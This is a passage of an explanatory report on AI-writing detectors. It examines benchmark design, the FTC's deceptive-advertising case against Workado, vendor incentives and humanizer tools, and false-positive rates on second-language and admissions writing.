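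Adam and colleagues also seem to have made a mistake much like the one GPTZero complains about. They calculated Pangram's AUROC by adding up its outputs for the non-human classes as if those outputs were probabilities. But the outputs they describe are shares of the document, so a text that is 30% AI would score 0.3 regardless of Pangram's confidence. This would affect only Pangram's AUROC, since they took its accuracy from its labels.

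RAID, a public benchmark that Liam Dugan and colleagues released in 2024, addresses the threshold problem. It contains more than six million AI texts, along with human texts for comparison. The organizers adjust each detector's threshold until it flags 5% of the human texts, then measure how much AI text it catches, so a detector can't improve its score by flagging more of everything. Requarth (2026), in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, summarizes the original finding that most detectors did badly when they had to keep false positives low.

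That finding describes the detectors of 2024. RAID also has a public leaderboard, where developers submit their detectors' scores for texts whose labels the organizers keep secret, so developers can't tune a detector to the answers. But the AI texts come from models such as GPT-2, GPT-4 and Llama 2, so a high rank is weak evidence that a detector works on text from current models. The 5% false positive rate is also far too high for a school, which would wrongly flag one human essay in 20.

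### What counts as "AI"

Testers count "Mixed" verdicts differently. GPTZero counts them as AI in its benchmarks, while Epoch AI counted them as errors. A "Mixed" verdict on a wholly AI text is therefore correct under GPTZero's rule but wrong under Epoch AI's, while on a human text it is a false positive under both.

The false positive rate can also change a lot depending on whether a study counts milder labels as flags. Emi and Spero found that an updated GPTZero flagged 7.7% of the 91 TOEFL essays (seven essays) if they counted "Possible AI Content" as a flag, and 1.1% (one essay) if they didn't.

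The labels have different definitions. Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* reports that Pangram labels a text "AI" if it attributes more than 80% of the text to AI. A drop from 82% to 78% would therefore change the label to "Mixed".

GPTZero has no consistent category for human drafts that a language model has polished. Adam and colleagues classify them as AI, while GPTZero's *What do AI subclass categories mean?* classifies them as "Mixed". A tester who counts only "AI" labels would get different results under the two schemes, even if the detector behaved identically.

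### Versions that nobody names

GPTZero released 15 models in 2025, about one every 24 days, so a study that takes six months to publish may describe a model that is seven releases old. Adam and Cui therefore give a version number or test date for every detector they evaluate, which is good practice.

GPTZero's version labels for Pangram don't always agree. Thomas and Adam give Pangram 3.1 a recall of 94.89% on texts in 24 languages. Adam and colleagues report the same result, rounded to 94.9%, but attribute it to Pangram 2.0. If Adam and colleagues' paper is right, Thomas and Adam actually compared versions 2.0 and 3.2 on these texts, not 3.1 and 3.2.

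### Two detectors on the same newspapers

Disagreement between detectors matters more when nobody knows who wrote the texts. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran Pangram on 186,507 articles that American newspapers published online that summer for *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. Pangram labeled 9% of them "AI-generated" or "Mixed". Its founders, Emi and Spero, were part of the research team.

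As a check, the team took 500 articles that Pangram had called AI and 500 that it had called human, and ran GPTZero on them:

| | GPTZero: human | GPTZero: AI or mixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Pangram: human** | 490 | 10 |
| **Pangram: AI** | 108 | 392 |

Pangram and GPTZero agreed on 88.2% of the articles. Russell and colleagues suggest that the detectors disagreed mainly because they treat mixed text differently, but this is hard to accept because the sample left out articles that Pangram had labeled "Mixed", and the team counted GPTZero's "Mixed" labels as AI. Pangram labeled 108 articles as AI that GPTZero labeled as human.

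GPTZero was probably wrong about most of those. Pangram flagged only five of 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022, or 0.1%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 190 of the 186,507 news articles, but it flagged about 17,000. Local news may be harder for Pangram than opinion pieces in national newspapers, but its false positive rate would have to be many times higher to explain so many flags.

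The 88.2% figure also depends on the sample's even split between AI and human articles. Among 10,000 typical articles from the study, Pangram would label about 520 "AI-generated" and 9,090 human. If GPTZero agreed with Pangram as often as it did in the sample, it would flag about 590 of these articles, including only about 410 of Pangram's 520. So the two detectors could give similar estimates of how much AI text newspapers publish while disagreeing about many individual articles.

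### Three op-eds with changing labels

The newspaper study also led to a dispute over individual writers. James Taranto of the Wall Street Journal checked three of the paper's op-eds that the study had listed as AI-generated. Requarth quotes his results, which are set out here without the writers' names:

| Op-ed | Label in the study | Label in the researchers' database | Result on Pangram's website | Writer's account |
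|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | AI | Mixed | 100% human | Used ChatGPT to check grammar but did not paste in its text |
| B | AI | AI | 44% AI, 56% human | Used no AI |
| C | AI | Mixed | 100% AI | Sometimes pasted in AI-edited text |

None of the three op-eds got the same label in all three places. Taranto thought this was enough to discredit any accusation based on Pangram.

The most likely cause is a change of version. Russell and colleagues used Pangram 2.0, while the links in their paper lead to results from version 3.2. But they say the two versions gave consistent labels, which doesn't fit what Taranto found. The text may also have differed, since the researchers took the op-eds from a newspaper archive and Taranto may have copied them from elsewhere.

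Requarth first argued that detectors like Pangram were suitable only for studying trends across many texts. After consulting independent computer scientists, he added a correction on April 17, 2026, saying that Pangram was quite accurate on fully AI-generated text, even in short passages. He still thinks that companies play down the errors their detectors make in real use. The op-eds support this narrower view, because at least one may have contained AI-edited text, which detectors label much less reliably. Some wrong labels are tolerable in a study of trends, but a wrong label on one of these op-eds would misrepresent a named writer's work.

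### Detectors that outsiders can't test

Adam and Cui complain that competitors can't evaluate Turnitin because it gives access only to educators, and they make a similar complaint about Copyleaks, which blocked their account. They concede that vendors have reason to be careful, because a detector's results could be used to make humanizers better. But GPTZero's claim to be "the most accurate solution available" can't cover products it was unable to test.

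Access to the test texts is also limited. Pangram complained in 2025 that GPTZero did not release its evaluation data. Adam and Cui now say they publish almost every benchmark, but they share the texts for three of the four sets in their headline average only with qualified researchers, citing copyright and data-use rules. Anyone can check the results on Emi and Spero's public 2024 benchmark, but competitors can also train on its texts, which makes it less useful over time.

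### How many texts does a claim need?

A detector that makes no errors in a test may still have a false positive rate well above zero. If its true rate is *p*, the chance of no false flags in *n* independent human texts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

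This "rule of three" gives an upper bound with 95% confidence. For Epoch AI's 495 human passages, none of which Pangram or GPTZero flagged, the bound is 0.6%. But if a detector always treated the five passages by each author alike, the test would have had only 99 independent cases, and the bound would rise to 3%. The appropriate bound is probably between these two figures.

In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, Reagle ran Pangram on 278 pieces of student writing from before ChatGPT, and it called all of them human. This puts its false positive rate on such work below about 1.1%. The result is useful because the texts are real coursework, but the sample is too small to tell an excellent detector from one that wrongly flags one student text in 200.

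Pangram advertises a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000. To support that claim, a tester would need to check about 30,000 human texts with no false flags, or about 47,000 with one. Pangram charged $376 per 1,000 documents in the comparison by Desai and colleagues. At that price, checking 30,000 texts would cost about $11,300, which may be one reason independent tests are much smaller.

Pangram has enough data to test such claims itself. But Russell and colleagues cite a company false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 (0.001%) for news, while their own check on old opinion articles found a rate of about 1 in 1,000. The two figures don't strictly contradict each other, because the articles were of a different kind, but a very low rate on one collection may not hold on another, however many texts the company tested.

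Small samples also make comparisons between detectors unreliable. Pangram's 2025 page compares false positive rates on writing by non-native speakers. It gives 0.032% for Pangram, based on 25,021 texts, and 1.1% for GPTZero, based on 91. GPTZero's figure comes from a single false flag, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03% to 6%. Pangram may well be better on such writing, but these figures don't establish it.

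### What a fair test should report

Epoch AI's report is a good example for other testers. It names the exact version of each detector, gives error counts as well as percentages, and breaks them down by genre and language model. It also shows how the results would change if "Mixed" verdicts counted as detections.

A tester should also give the date of the test and run all the detectors at about the same time, so that a new version of one product isn't compared with old versions of the others. The report should state which output field and threshold the tester used, how many texts each detector failed to process, and how the tester knows who wrote each text. It should include the prompts used to generate the AI texts, and say whether any vendor paid for the test or could have trained its detector on the test texts.

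Testers should also keep the complete API responses and, where copyright allows, publish them with the texts. A vendor that objects to the choice of field or label could then rescore the original results instead of presenting results from a newer model as a correction.

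## Do vendors' incentives explain weak detectors and inflated claims?

Detector companies earn money whether or not their verdicts are right. Critics often blame this for both weak products and exaggerated advertising, but the evidence is much stronger for the advertising. The best-documented example is the deceptive-advertising case that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought against a company called Workado.

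### The Workado case

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, is an Arizona company that sells tools for producing marketing copy. It put a detector online in November 2022 for limited free use, and from September 2023 to August 2024 it also sold unlimited use for $49 a month. Until about June 21, 2024, it advertised that the detector could tell human text from AI text with 98% or 98.3% accuracy, whether the AI text came from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude or Google's Bard. It also advertised that the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays.

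According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado's detector used a free model that the company had neither built nor trained. Two students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis, training it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The training data contained no blog posts or Wikipedia entries, and no text from Claude, Bard or GPT-4.

The FTC alleges that Workado took its accuracy figure from results on academic text published by two students, Sivesind and Winje. Their paper, *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, reports 98.2% accuracy on research abstracts for the model Workado used. The students also offered other free detectors trained partly on Wikipedia introductions, but Workado used the one trained only on academic text.

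Workado never tested the model on marketing copy, which was most of what its customers submitted. The students had tested it on non-academic writing and put the results online. The model's best accuracy on a mix of human and AI texts was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI texts.

When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it called the 53% an accuracy rate from independent testing and quoted an official who said the product "did no better than a coin toss". The testers were independent of Workado, but they had developed the model. Though far worse than advertised, the detector was better than guessing. The 53.2% is recall, the share of AI texts the model caught, not accuracy. If it comes from the same test as the 74.5%, and half the texts in that test were human, the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of human texts, while a coin toss would have flagged half.

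Content at Scale had also come last among the tools listed from the spring 2023 test of 14 detectors, labeling all 54 documents human. It may have been running a different model then, since the company announced on its website in October that accuracy had "now" reached 98.3%.

### What the settlement requires

The FTC made a settlement final on August 21, 2025. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and it did not have to pay any money, as the watchdog group Truth in Advertising noted when the terms were proposed. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, the company must:

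- make no claim about how well its detectors work, on text or images, unless the claim is not misleading and Workado already has competent and reliable evidence for it
- keep the test data and analyses behind any such claim, with a record of how it kept training and test texts apart and why the test texts suit the product's expected use
- email its detector subscribers about the settlement
- report on its compliance after one year, then annually for three more years

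The order lasts at least 20 years, and each violation can cost up to $53,088. Workado can keep selling the detector. The FTC wrote the email to customers, which suggests using the tool "as a guide to further improve your writing".

The most useful requirement is to justify the choice of test texts, because Workado wrongly applied a result on research abstracts to marketing copy. But customers may never see the evidence. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a requirement to post a summary of the evidence on the product's web pages within a day of making a claim. The final order doesn't include this requirement, although one of its definitions still refers to the missing provision by title. The FTC told commenters that it had not changed the proposed order, so the requirement may have been removed while the settlement was still in draft.

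Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing of Workado's detector. The FTC refused, saying that its order already adequately addressed the conduct in the complaint. The order applies only to Workado, though its competitors are subject to the same law on deceptive advertising.

### How a weak detector can keep selling

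Workado's customers were mainly marketers, but the usual argument about incentives concerns schools, which wanted a quick response to ChatGPT. Turnitin had a detector on the market within six months. The California State University system paid an extra $163,000 for it in 2025, bringing its Turnitin spending that year to over $1.1 million, according to Undark's *In California, Colleges Pay a Steep Price for Faulty AI Detectors* (2025).

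AI detection was therefore only about 15% of the bill. In the same investigation, the news organizations CalMatters and The Markup found that 57 Californian institutions had spent more than $15 million on Turnitin. Much of that money went on plagiarism checking, some of it long before ChatGPT existed.

Turnitin's existing contracts made its new detector easy to sell. Turnitin was already part of the systems students use to hand in work, where it scans every assignment by default. Administrators at the Cal State chancellor's office, Cal State Northridge and the Los Angeles community college district defended the contracts but told the reporters that they didn't use Turnitin in the courses they teach.

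Prices also vary in ways that software quality can't explain. The Markup (2025) found that California's community colleges pay more per student for Turnitin than Cal State does, even though they buy it as a group with over four times as many colleges. Cal State in turn pays more than the University of California, Berkeley.

Schools also have trouble checking the accuracy of the detectors they buy. A plagiarism report points to the source a student may have copied, so a teacher can compare the two texts, but an AI score comes with no source to check. When Vanderbilt University (2023) disabled Turnitin's detector, it complained that the company had not explained which patterns the tool looks for, beyond saying that they are common in AI writing. A school can measure false positives by running essays from before ChatGPT through the detector, but it has no equally simple way to count how many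 of its own students' AI essays the detector missed.

Neither kind of error directly harms the vendor. A false accusation harms a student, who didn't choose the product. When the detector misses an AI-written essay, the teacher usually doesn't know, and the student has no reason to complain.

A vendor that wants to keep its customers should prefer missing AI text to making false accusations, because accused students complain and their complaints reach the administrators who renew the contract. This makes it harder to blame incentives for false accusations, as some critics do. Turnitin seems to have become more willing to miss AI text. Undark reports that Turnitin misses much of the AI writing it scans, partly because the company has become more cautious about what it flags. Adam Kaiserman, who teaches English at a college near Los Angeles, says the best clues are invented quotations, which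 Turnitin isn't good at catching.

### Advertised accuracy and the small print

Vendors that advertise low error rates also tell customers not to rely on the results. Originality.ai's announcement of version 5.0 included the test in which the detector wrongly flagged one of 91 TOEFL essays. The company's *Terms And Conditions* describe results as "probabilistic estimates" that language, genre, editing, short length and other factors may affect. The terms also prohibit users from treating a result as conclusive proof that someone did or did not use AI.

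Requarth quotes a stricter clause from the company's terms, which bars customers from using results in ways that could have a "legal or material impact" on the writer. The clause mentions decisions about education and employment, so a university that obeyed it could hardly use a flag in a misconduct case.

Turnitin states that it flags about one in 100 fully human documents, according to Lone Star College's guidance for teachers. In guidance quoted by the University of San Diego, Turnitin warns that its detector "may not always be accurate" and should not be the sole basis for action against a student. Turnitin's *What should I do if the AI Writing score is high?* recommends using the score to start a conversation, not to punish. This guidance is advice to teachers, unlike Originality.ai's restrictions, which are part of a contract.

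Such warnings shift responsibility from the vendor to whoever acts on the score. The University of Texas at Austin prohibits using outside AI detectors to evaluate student work, and Requarth quotes its warning to staff that anyone who buys one on a personal credit card may be "personally liable" for damages or legal costs.

Still, a disclaimer is weak evidence that a detector is inaccurate, because accurate detectors come with them too. If Turnitin's claimed false positive rate of one in 100 is exactly right, a teacher who checks 200 honest essays should still expect two false flags, so the advice not to rely on the score alone is correct. In Pangram's 2024 technical report, Emi and Spero "strongly discourage" using their classifier as the only judge of academic integrity, although Pangram had the fewest false positives in the Chicago test.

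The more reasonable complaint is that the 98% accuracy claim was more prominent than the results that contradicted it. Workado put the claim in its advertisements, while the results were on the website where the students had published their model.

### Selling both detection and rewriting

Students who fear a false accusation are also customers. The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era*, a New York Times report from July 2026, found that even honest students often pay $10 to $20 a month for tools that scan their work before they submit it and rewrite passages that look AI-generated. According to Times Higher Education's *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy*, some students pay sellers on e-commerce sites a few dollars for a report from the detector their own university uses, then edit their essays until the score drops. It is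 unclear how the sellers get access to the detector.

A company that sells both detection and rewriting can profit from the fear that its own detector creates. Workado did this openly on its website. It advertised that its detector would flag even human-written text "if it sounds robotic", which presented false positives as writing advice, and it offered a paraphrasing tool to fix the problem. In a later version of the site, it promised to turn AI text into "undetectable AI content".

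QuillBot is in a similar position because it now offers a free detector alongside its paraphrasing tool, which produced the reworded ChatGPT texts that detectors mostly missed in the spring 2023 test. In a small test of 11 free detectors by the market research agency IntoTheMinds, QuillBot's had the highest overall score, 91.25%, but did poorly on text from a newer ChatGPT model.

Grammarly has the widest range of products on both sides. It began as a grammar checker and now also has a detector, a humanizer, a paraphraser, a text generator and a tool that helps professors look for AI use in a document's version history. The company tells students to use text generation responsibly and to cite it, but in a TikTok post it invites them to "spot AI phrasing and choose edits that feel true to you". George Cusack, who directs AI initiatives at Carleton College, told the Times that he found apps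 sold as "help" more of a problem than those sold openly for cheating.

In June 2026 Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly, agreed to buy GPTZero. Dina (2026), in *Superhuman buys GPTZero*, reports that Superhuman did not disclose the price. Superhuman presents the purchase as part of an "authenticity layer" for writers who want their work to reflect their own voice and readers who want to know where a text came from. But in the Times report, its head of education, Jenny Maxwell, called the race between detection and evasion "ultimately, a dead end". She argues that people and AI will produce most future writing together and that teachers should accept this.

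Grammarly has an obvious conflict of interest because it offers both an AI detector and a humanizer, but this hasn't led its detector to accuse large numbers of human writers. In GPTZero's benchmark of peer reviews, nearly all of the Grammarly detector's errors were AI texts it failed to flag. A company trying to frighten people into buying a humanizer would want its detector to flag human writing instead.

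GPTZero now has a different conflict of interest, because it trains on output from commercial humanizers and its new owner sells one, Grammarly's. The owner could supply unlimited examples of text rewritten by that humanizer, which would make GPTZero unusually good at catching such text, or it could prefer that GPTZero let the text pass. An outside tester could look for either effect by running the same AI passages through Grammarly's humanizer and several others, then comparing how many GPTZero catches from each.

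Some companies try to sell users a rewrite of their text whatever the detector's verdict. A writer for Search Engine Journal submitted an article from 2014 to a detector, which scored it 100% human and then offered to humanize it.

### Detectors that flag everything

The clearest case of detectors making money from their errors comes from the news agency AFP, whose fact-checkers tested three websites, JustDone AI, TextGuard and Refinely. The Star published AFP's March 30 report as *Dubious AI detectors drive 'pay-to-humanise' scam* (2026). JustDone scored a human-written news report about the US-Iran war as 88% AI, then offered to remove the supposed traces of AI for up to $9.99. The other two sites made similar errors and also tried to charge for fixing them.

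AFP gave the sites several human-written samples in Dutch, Greek, Hungarian and English, including passages from a Hungarian classic of 1916. The sites gave every sample a high AI score, and did the same for nonsense text. JustDone and Refinely also seemed to work without an internet connection, which suggested to AFP that their results might be scripted. A small model can run offline in a web browser, so this doesn't prove scripting. But the high scores for both nonsense and a 1916 novel are strong evidence that the scores don't depend on who wrote the text.

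A site like this can look convincing to someone who tries it only on ChatGPT text, because a detector that flags everything catches all AI text. The false flags show up only when someone tests human writing. Debora Weber-Wulff, who led the spring 2023 test, told AFP that these products were "not AI detectors but scams" to sell a rewriting tool. She added that the tool often replaces ordinary phrases with nonsensical ones.

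JustDone replied that no detector can guarantee complete accuracy and that its free version uses a lighter model because of high demand. TextGuard's support team said its results "are considered accurate within our technology". Neither reply explains why nonsense would score as AI.

The damage can extend beyond the people who pay. In early 2026, pro-government influencers in Hungary shared JustDone screenshots to support an unfounded claim that AI had written an entire document about the opposition's election campaign. Two of the three sites also claimed to have users at leading institutions such as Cornell, but Cornell told AFP that it has no established relationship with any detector company.

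AFP's findings come from three websites, so they don't show how common such products are, and they aren't evidence about the accuracy of GPTZero or Pangram. But they help explain why someone who has tried a free detector might distrust all detectors.

### The dispute over Pangram

Pangram has faced the opposite complaint, that it uses an accurate product irresponsibly. Max Spero, its chief executive, calls himself a "slop janitor" and has used Pangram's results to accuse journalists of using AI on social media. In February 2026 he wrote about a journalist at a British newspaper after Pangram had checked 871 of the journalist's articles, spanning six years. He said it had classified nine from two weeks of that month as fully AI-generated, and he called the results "receipts".

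Requarth objects that Spero was willing to risk a journalist's reputation on the classifier, even though Spero's own technical report had warned against deciding a student's case on its result alone. Requarth also criticizes the newspaper study, four of whose authors were Pangram employees. The study's lead author, Jenna Russell, said the team reported overall trends and accused nobody. But the study included a table of named writers, and two days after Spero's post she reminded her followers that they could search its database for "AI slop".

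Requarth sees this as a possible commercial strategy, in which Pangram's staff help write a study, newspapers report it, and the chief executive, Spero, stirs up anger online. Worried publishers would then buy subscriptions, and authors would pay to check their own work in case they are accused next. Requarth allows that Spero may instead be on a sincere moral crusade and too confident in his product, and says he can't tell which explanation is right.

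After arguing with Spero online, Requarth published a correction on April 17 accepting that Pangram is quite accurate on fully AI-written text. He did not withdraw his objection to the public accusations.

The nine articles are better evidence than a single flag. The newspaper researchers measured a false positive rate of about one in 1,000 on old opinion pieces. At that rate, Pangram would wrongly flag roughly one of the 871 articles. Nine false flags in two weeks would be very unlikely if the errors were independent, but they may not be, because one writer's style could trigger false flags repeatedly. Testing the journalist's articles from before ChatGPT would be a good check, because the same style should trigger false flags there too. Even a correct flag can't show how the AI text got there or whether an editor had approved it.

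Spero defends Pangram by saying that it picks up signals "much deeper than surface-level style", and that only a language model can effortlessly make choices consistent with a language model. Pangram's results in the Chicago and Epoch AI tests support him on accuracy, and no Pangram employee co-wrote those studies. The Reuters Institute also says that Pangram tends to do very well in independent evaluations but is not foolproof.

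In August Spero told CJR that he struggled to persuade people who had already seen "a dozen AI detectors that sucked". He said journalism needs more transparency as AI use grows, and he hoped Pangram would encourage publications to write guidelines for it. The profile doesn't include an answer to the complaint about naming journalists. The controversies had not hurt Pangram's business by then. The newsletter platform Substack had agreed to let readers scan posts with Pangram, and in July the investment firm Menlo Ventures had raised $9 million for the company.

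### Similar motives, different detectors

Companies that sell to similar customers make detectors that differ in quality, so incentives alone can't explain how good a detector is. GPTZero, Pangram and Originality.ai all charge customers who have trouble checking the verdicts, but in Epoch AI's test only Originality.ai wrongly flagged any human writing.

Detectors have also failed when their makers had little to gain from exaggerating. OpenAI released its 2023 classifier for free, published its poor results and withdrew it within six months. Several free research detectors did badly in recent tests. Their makers weren't selling anything to schools, so the poor results must have a technical explanation.

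Workado probably sold a weak detector because it saved money by using a free model and skipping the tests, and its customers couldn't easily tell. It also sold rewriting, so to boost those sales it would have wanted a detector that flagged too much text as AI, but the model it chose mainly erred by calling AI text human.

A vendor that accuses too many people also risks its reputation. Vanderbilt disabled Turnitin's detector in August 2023. Montclair State University's *Automatic Detection of AI Writing* reports that Montclair did the same that November, after Michigan State, Northwestern and others. According to Montclair, Turnitin had by then acknowledged that its error rate might be higher than it first suggested.

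Concern for their reputation only weakly restrains vendors, however. In 2025 almost three-quarters of California's community colleges still used Turnitin, as did every Cal State campus except Cal Poly San Luis Obispo. Cal Poly canceled its contract in 2024 because too few of its teachers used the software to justify the cost. Turnitin may lose little business over poor AI detection as long as colleges want its plagiarism checker. A website that sells one-off rewrites has even less reason to protect its reputation, since it doesn't need repeat customers.

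Bad detectors also damage the reputation of good ones. Spero's complaint about skeptical customers is an example. The FTC official who compared Workado's product to a coin toss similarly said that misleading claims make it harder for legitimate companies to reach consumers.

What a company says about its detector can be wrong in either direction, or simply unproven:

| Detector | What its maker stated | What testers measured |
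|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's classifier | Catches 26% of AI texts and flags 9% of human ones, on a difficult test set | 54% of 54 documents correct, no human texts flagged |
| ZeroGPT | 98% accurate | 59% of the same 54 documents correct |
| Workado | 98.3% accurate | 53.2% of non-academic AI texts caught |
| Pangram | Flags about 1 in 10,000 human texts | None of Epoch AI's 495 human passages flagged |

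OpenAI was honest about its poor detector, while Workado and ZeroGPT advertised figures that their products didn't reach in these tests. Pangram's detector is good, but 495 passages are far too few to confirm a rate of one in 10,000.

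## When is human writing flagged as AI?

The belief that detectors are biased against people writing in a second language comes mainly from one experiment in March 2023. Universities still cite its finding, which was true of the detectors available at the time, but later tests of the leading products have found little or no such bias.

### The TOEFL essays

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors, including GPTZero, ZeroGPT, Originality.ai and OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector. They used 91 TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum, all from 2020 or earlier, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged about 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

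Liang and colleagues attributed the false flags to the detectors' reliance on perplexity, which is low when text is predictable. Language learners tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their writing more predictable. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

To test this explanation, Liang and colleagues used ChatGPT to change the essays' vocabulary. When they asked it to make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's, the average share flagged as AI fell from 61% to 12%. When they asked it to simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, the share rose from 5% to 57%.

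The second half of this experiment is weaker than the first because ChatGPT had simplified the American essays, so some detectors may have picked up real traces of AI. Such traces can't explain the TOEFL result, because AI editing made those essays look less like AI text to the detectors.

Another weakness of the original comparison is that the two groups differed in age, task and subject as well as in their command of English. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, but 91 essays are enough to detect an error rate as high as 61%.

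### Later tests on second-language writers

GPTZero's October 2023 update flagged at most seven of the 91 TOEFL essays. In 2024 Emi and Spero reported that their detector, Pangram, flagged none, although they had kept the essays out of its training data. They attributed this result to the training data, which included many texts by learners of English.

They also tested Pangram on two larger collections. It flagged none of 3,907 essays by school students learning English, and about five of 5,600 essays (0.09%) by undergraduates at Asian universities. Although a vendor ran the tests, these results are much stronger evidence than the clean score on the TOEFL essays. By the rule of three, no flags in 91 essays is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 3%, while no flags in 3,907 lowers that limit to below 0.1%.

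Researchers in Brussels have since done an independent test, which Requarth describes in *What a Better AI Detector Doesn't Fix*. They gave Pangram 40 master's theses that non-native speakers had submitted to their own faculty before 2019, and it flagged none. A detector that wrongly flagged one thesis in 50 would still have about a 45% chance of flagging none of the 40. The test rules out anything like the failures of 2023, but it can't show that the error rate is low enough for disciplinary use. A thesis also gives a detector far more text than a timed exam essay does.

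Turnitin was not among the seven detectors in the 2023 experiment. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin responded that it had found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. Pangram quotes Turnitin's published false positive rates for longer texts as 1.4% for second-language writers and 1.3% for native speakers. If those figures are right, Turnitin's overall false positive rate is a bigger problem than any bias against second-language writers.

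Comparing two versions of the same document isolates the effect of language better. For *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) obtained 135,389 academic documents by non-native speakers from Wordvice, an editing company where Jeong works. Each came with a version corrected by a native-speaking editor. Because the author and content stay the same, a change in a detector's score must come mostly from the language.

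Park and colleagues ran 13 open detectors on these documents. The table gives results for six of them on documents from 2018 to 2022, which the researchers treat as human-written:

| Detector | Original flagged | Edited version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
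| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Editing cut MAGE's false flags by more than half, but it raised Fast-DetectGPT's by a quarter and hardly changed the others', which suggests that awkward English isn't the general cause. The choice of detector mattered far more than the quality of the English. Park and colleagues didn't test any commercial products. This part of their study also contained no AI text, so Binoculars' excellent score doesn't show that it can detect AI writing.

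### Admissions essays from before ChatGPT

The private admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied give stronger evidence about commercial detectors. The table shows how often GPTZero 3.9 and Pangram 3.1 flagged essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect, when nearly every flag must be an error:

| What counts as a flag | Essays flagged, 2020 / 2021 / 2022 | Applicants with a flag, 2020 / 2021 / 2022 |
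|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.1% / 0.1% / 0.3% | 0.7% / 0.5% / 1.4% |
| GPTZero: "AI", any confidence | 0.3% / 0.3% / 0.4% | 1.7% / 1.3% / 1.8% |
| GPTZero: "AI" or "Mixed", any confidence | 1.4% / 1.0% / 1.6% | 6.4% / 4.7% / 6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.0% / 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.2% / 0.4% / 0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "Mixed" | 1.4% / 1.6% / 2.8% | 6.3% / 7.2% / 11.9% |

Both detectors were very accurate when only "AI" labels counted as flags. Counting "Mixed" labels too made Pangram's error rate well over ten times as high, and would have put almost one in eight honest applicants under suspicion in 2022. An admissions office that treats "Mixed" as proof of cheating will therefore get much less accurate results than the advertisements claim.

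Some of the 2022 flags may be correct, which might explain why both detectors flagged more essays that year than in 2021. The 2022 deadline was one day after ChatGPT's release, and earlier language models were already available, though Isley and colleagues assume that few applicants used them.

Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants, or for those who had taken the TOEFL or IELTS English tests. This is the most direct comparison available for current-style commercial detectors. But judging by the percentages and their standard errors, the strictest GPTZero rule wrongly flagged only about 30 applicants in the three years combined, so the researchers could have missed a modest difference between the groups.

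The study also found that leftover formatting, headers and essay questions in a file can cause a flag. When Isley and colleagues removed them before their final analysis, the label changed on 1,015 essays, 2.7% of the total, and 865 of those went from AI to non-AI. Applicants wrote some of these essays after ChatGPT's release, so not every change corrected an error. Still, anyone checking an essay should paste in only the student's own prose.

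### Short and formulaic writing

Short texts give a detector less evidence. Pangram describes its detector as particularly reliable on texts of more than a few hundred words in complete sentences. In the Chicago test, GPTZero and Pangram wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of reviews under 50 words. An anonymous web page, *Is Pangram useful?* (2026), reports that Pangram wrongly flags 2% to 4% of tweet-length passages and makes fewer errors on longer ones. An error rate measured on essays therefore shouldn't be applied to discussion posts or short exam answers.

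The evidence on formulaic writing is less clear. In the ABA Journal article *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*, Keith Altman, a lawyer who represents accused students, said that detectors often flag formal grammar and structured sentences. He added that many autistic students are at risk because their teachers have taught them to write plainly. A lawyer in this field mostly meets students whom a detector has flagged, so his experience can't show how often detectors flag such writing. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* also describes the earlier evidence about autistic writers as anecdotal.

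Stock phrases misled perplexity-based detectors, but a trained classifier can learn that people also write formulaic text, such as lab reports and cover letters. Of the 19 human-written texts that Originality.ai wrongly flagged in Epoch AI's test, 16 were fiction, so at most three were scientific papers, the most formulaic genre in the test. A detector's errors depend on its training, and users can't reliably predict them from how formulaic a text sounds.

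### How many flags are wrong?

The share of flags that are wrong depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of essays that AI wrote, so a false positive rate of 1% doesn't mean that 1% of flags are wrong.

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector that catches 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. If AI wrote 1,000 of the essays, the detector catches 900 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 human essays, so one in 11 of its flags is wrong. If AI wrote only 200, it catches 180 and wrongly flags 98, so more than a third of its flags are wrong.

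| AI-written essays among 10,000 | FPR | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1% | 4,500 | 50 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 90 | 9.1% |
| 200 | 1% | 180 | 98 | 35% |
| 200 | 0.01% | 180 | about 1 | 0.5% |

The number of falsely accused students hardly differs between the second and third rows. What changes is the number of real cases around them.

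A teacher can do the same calculation for one student by using odds:

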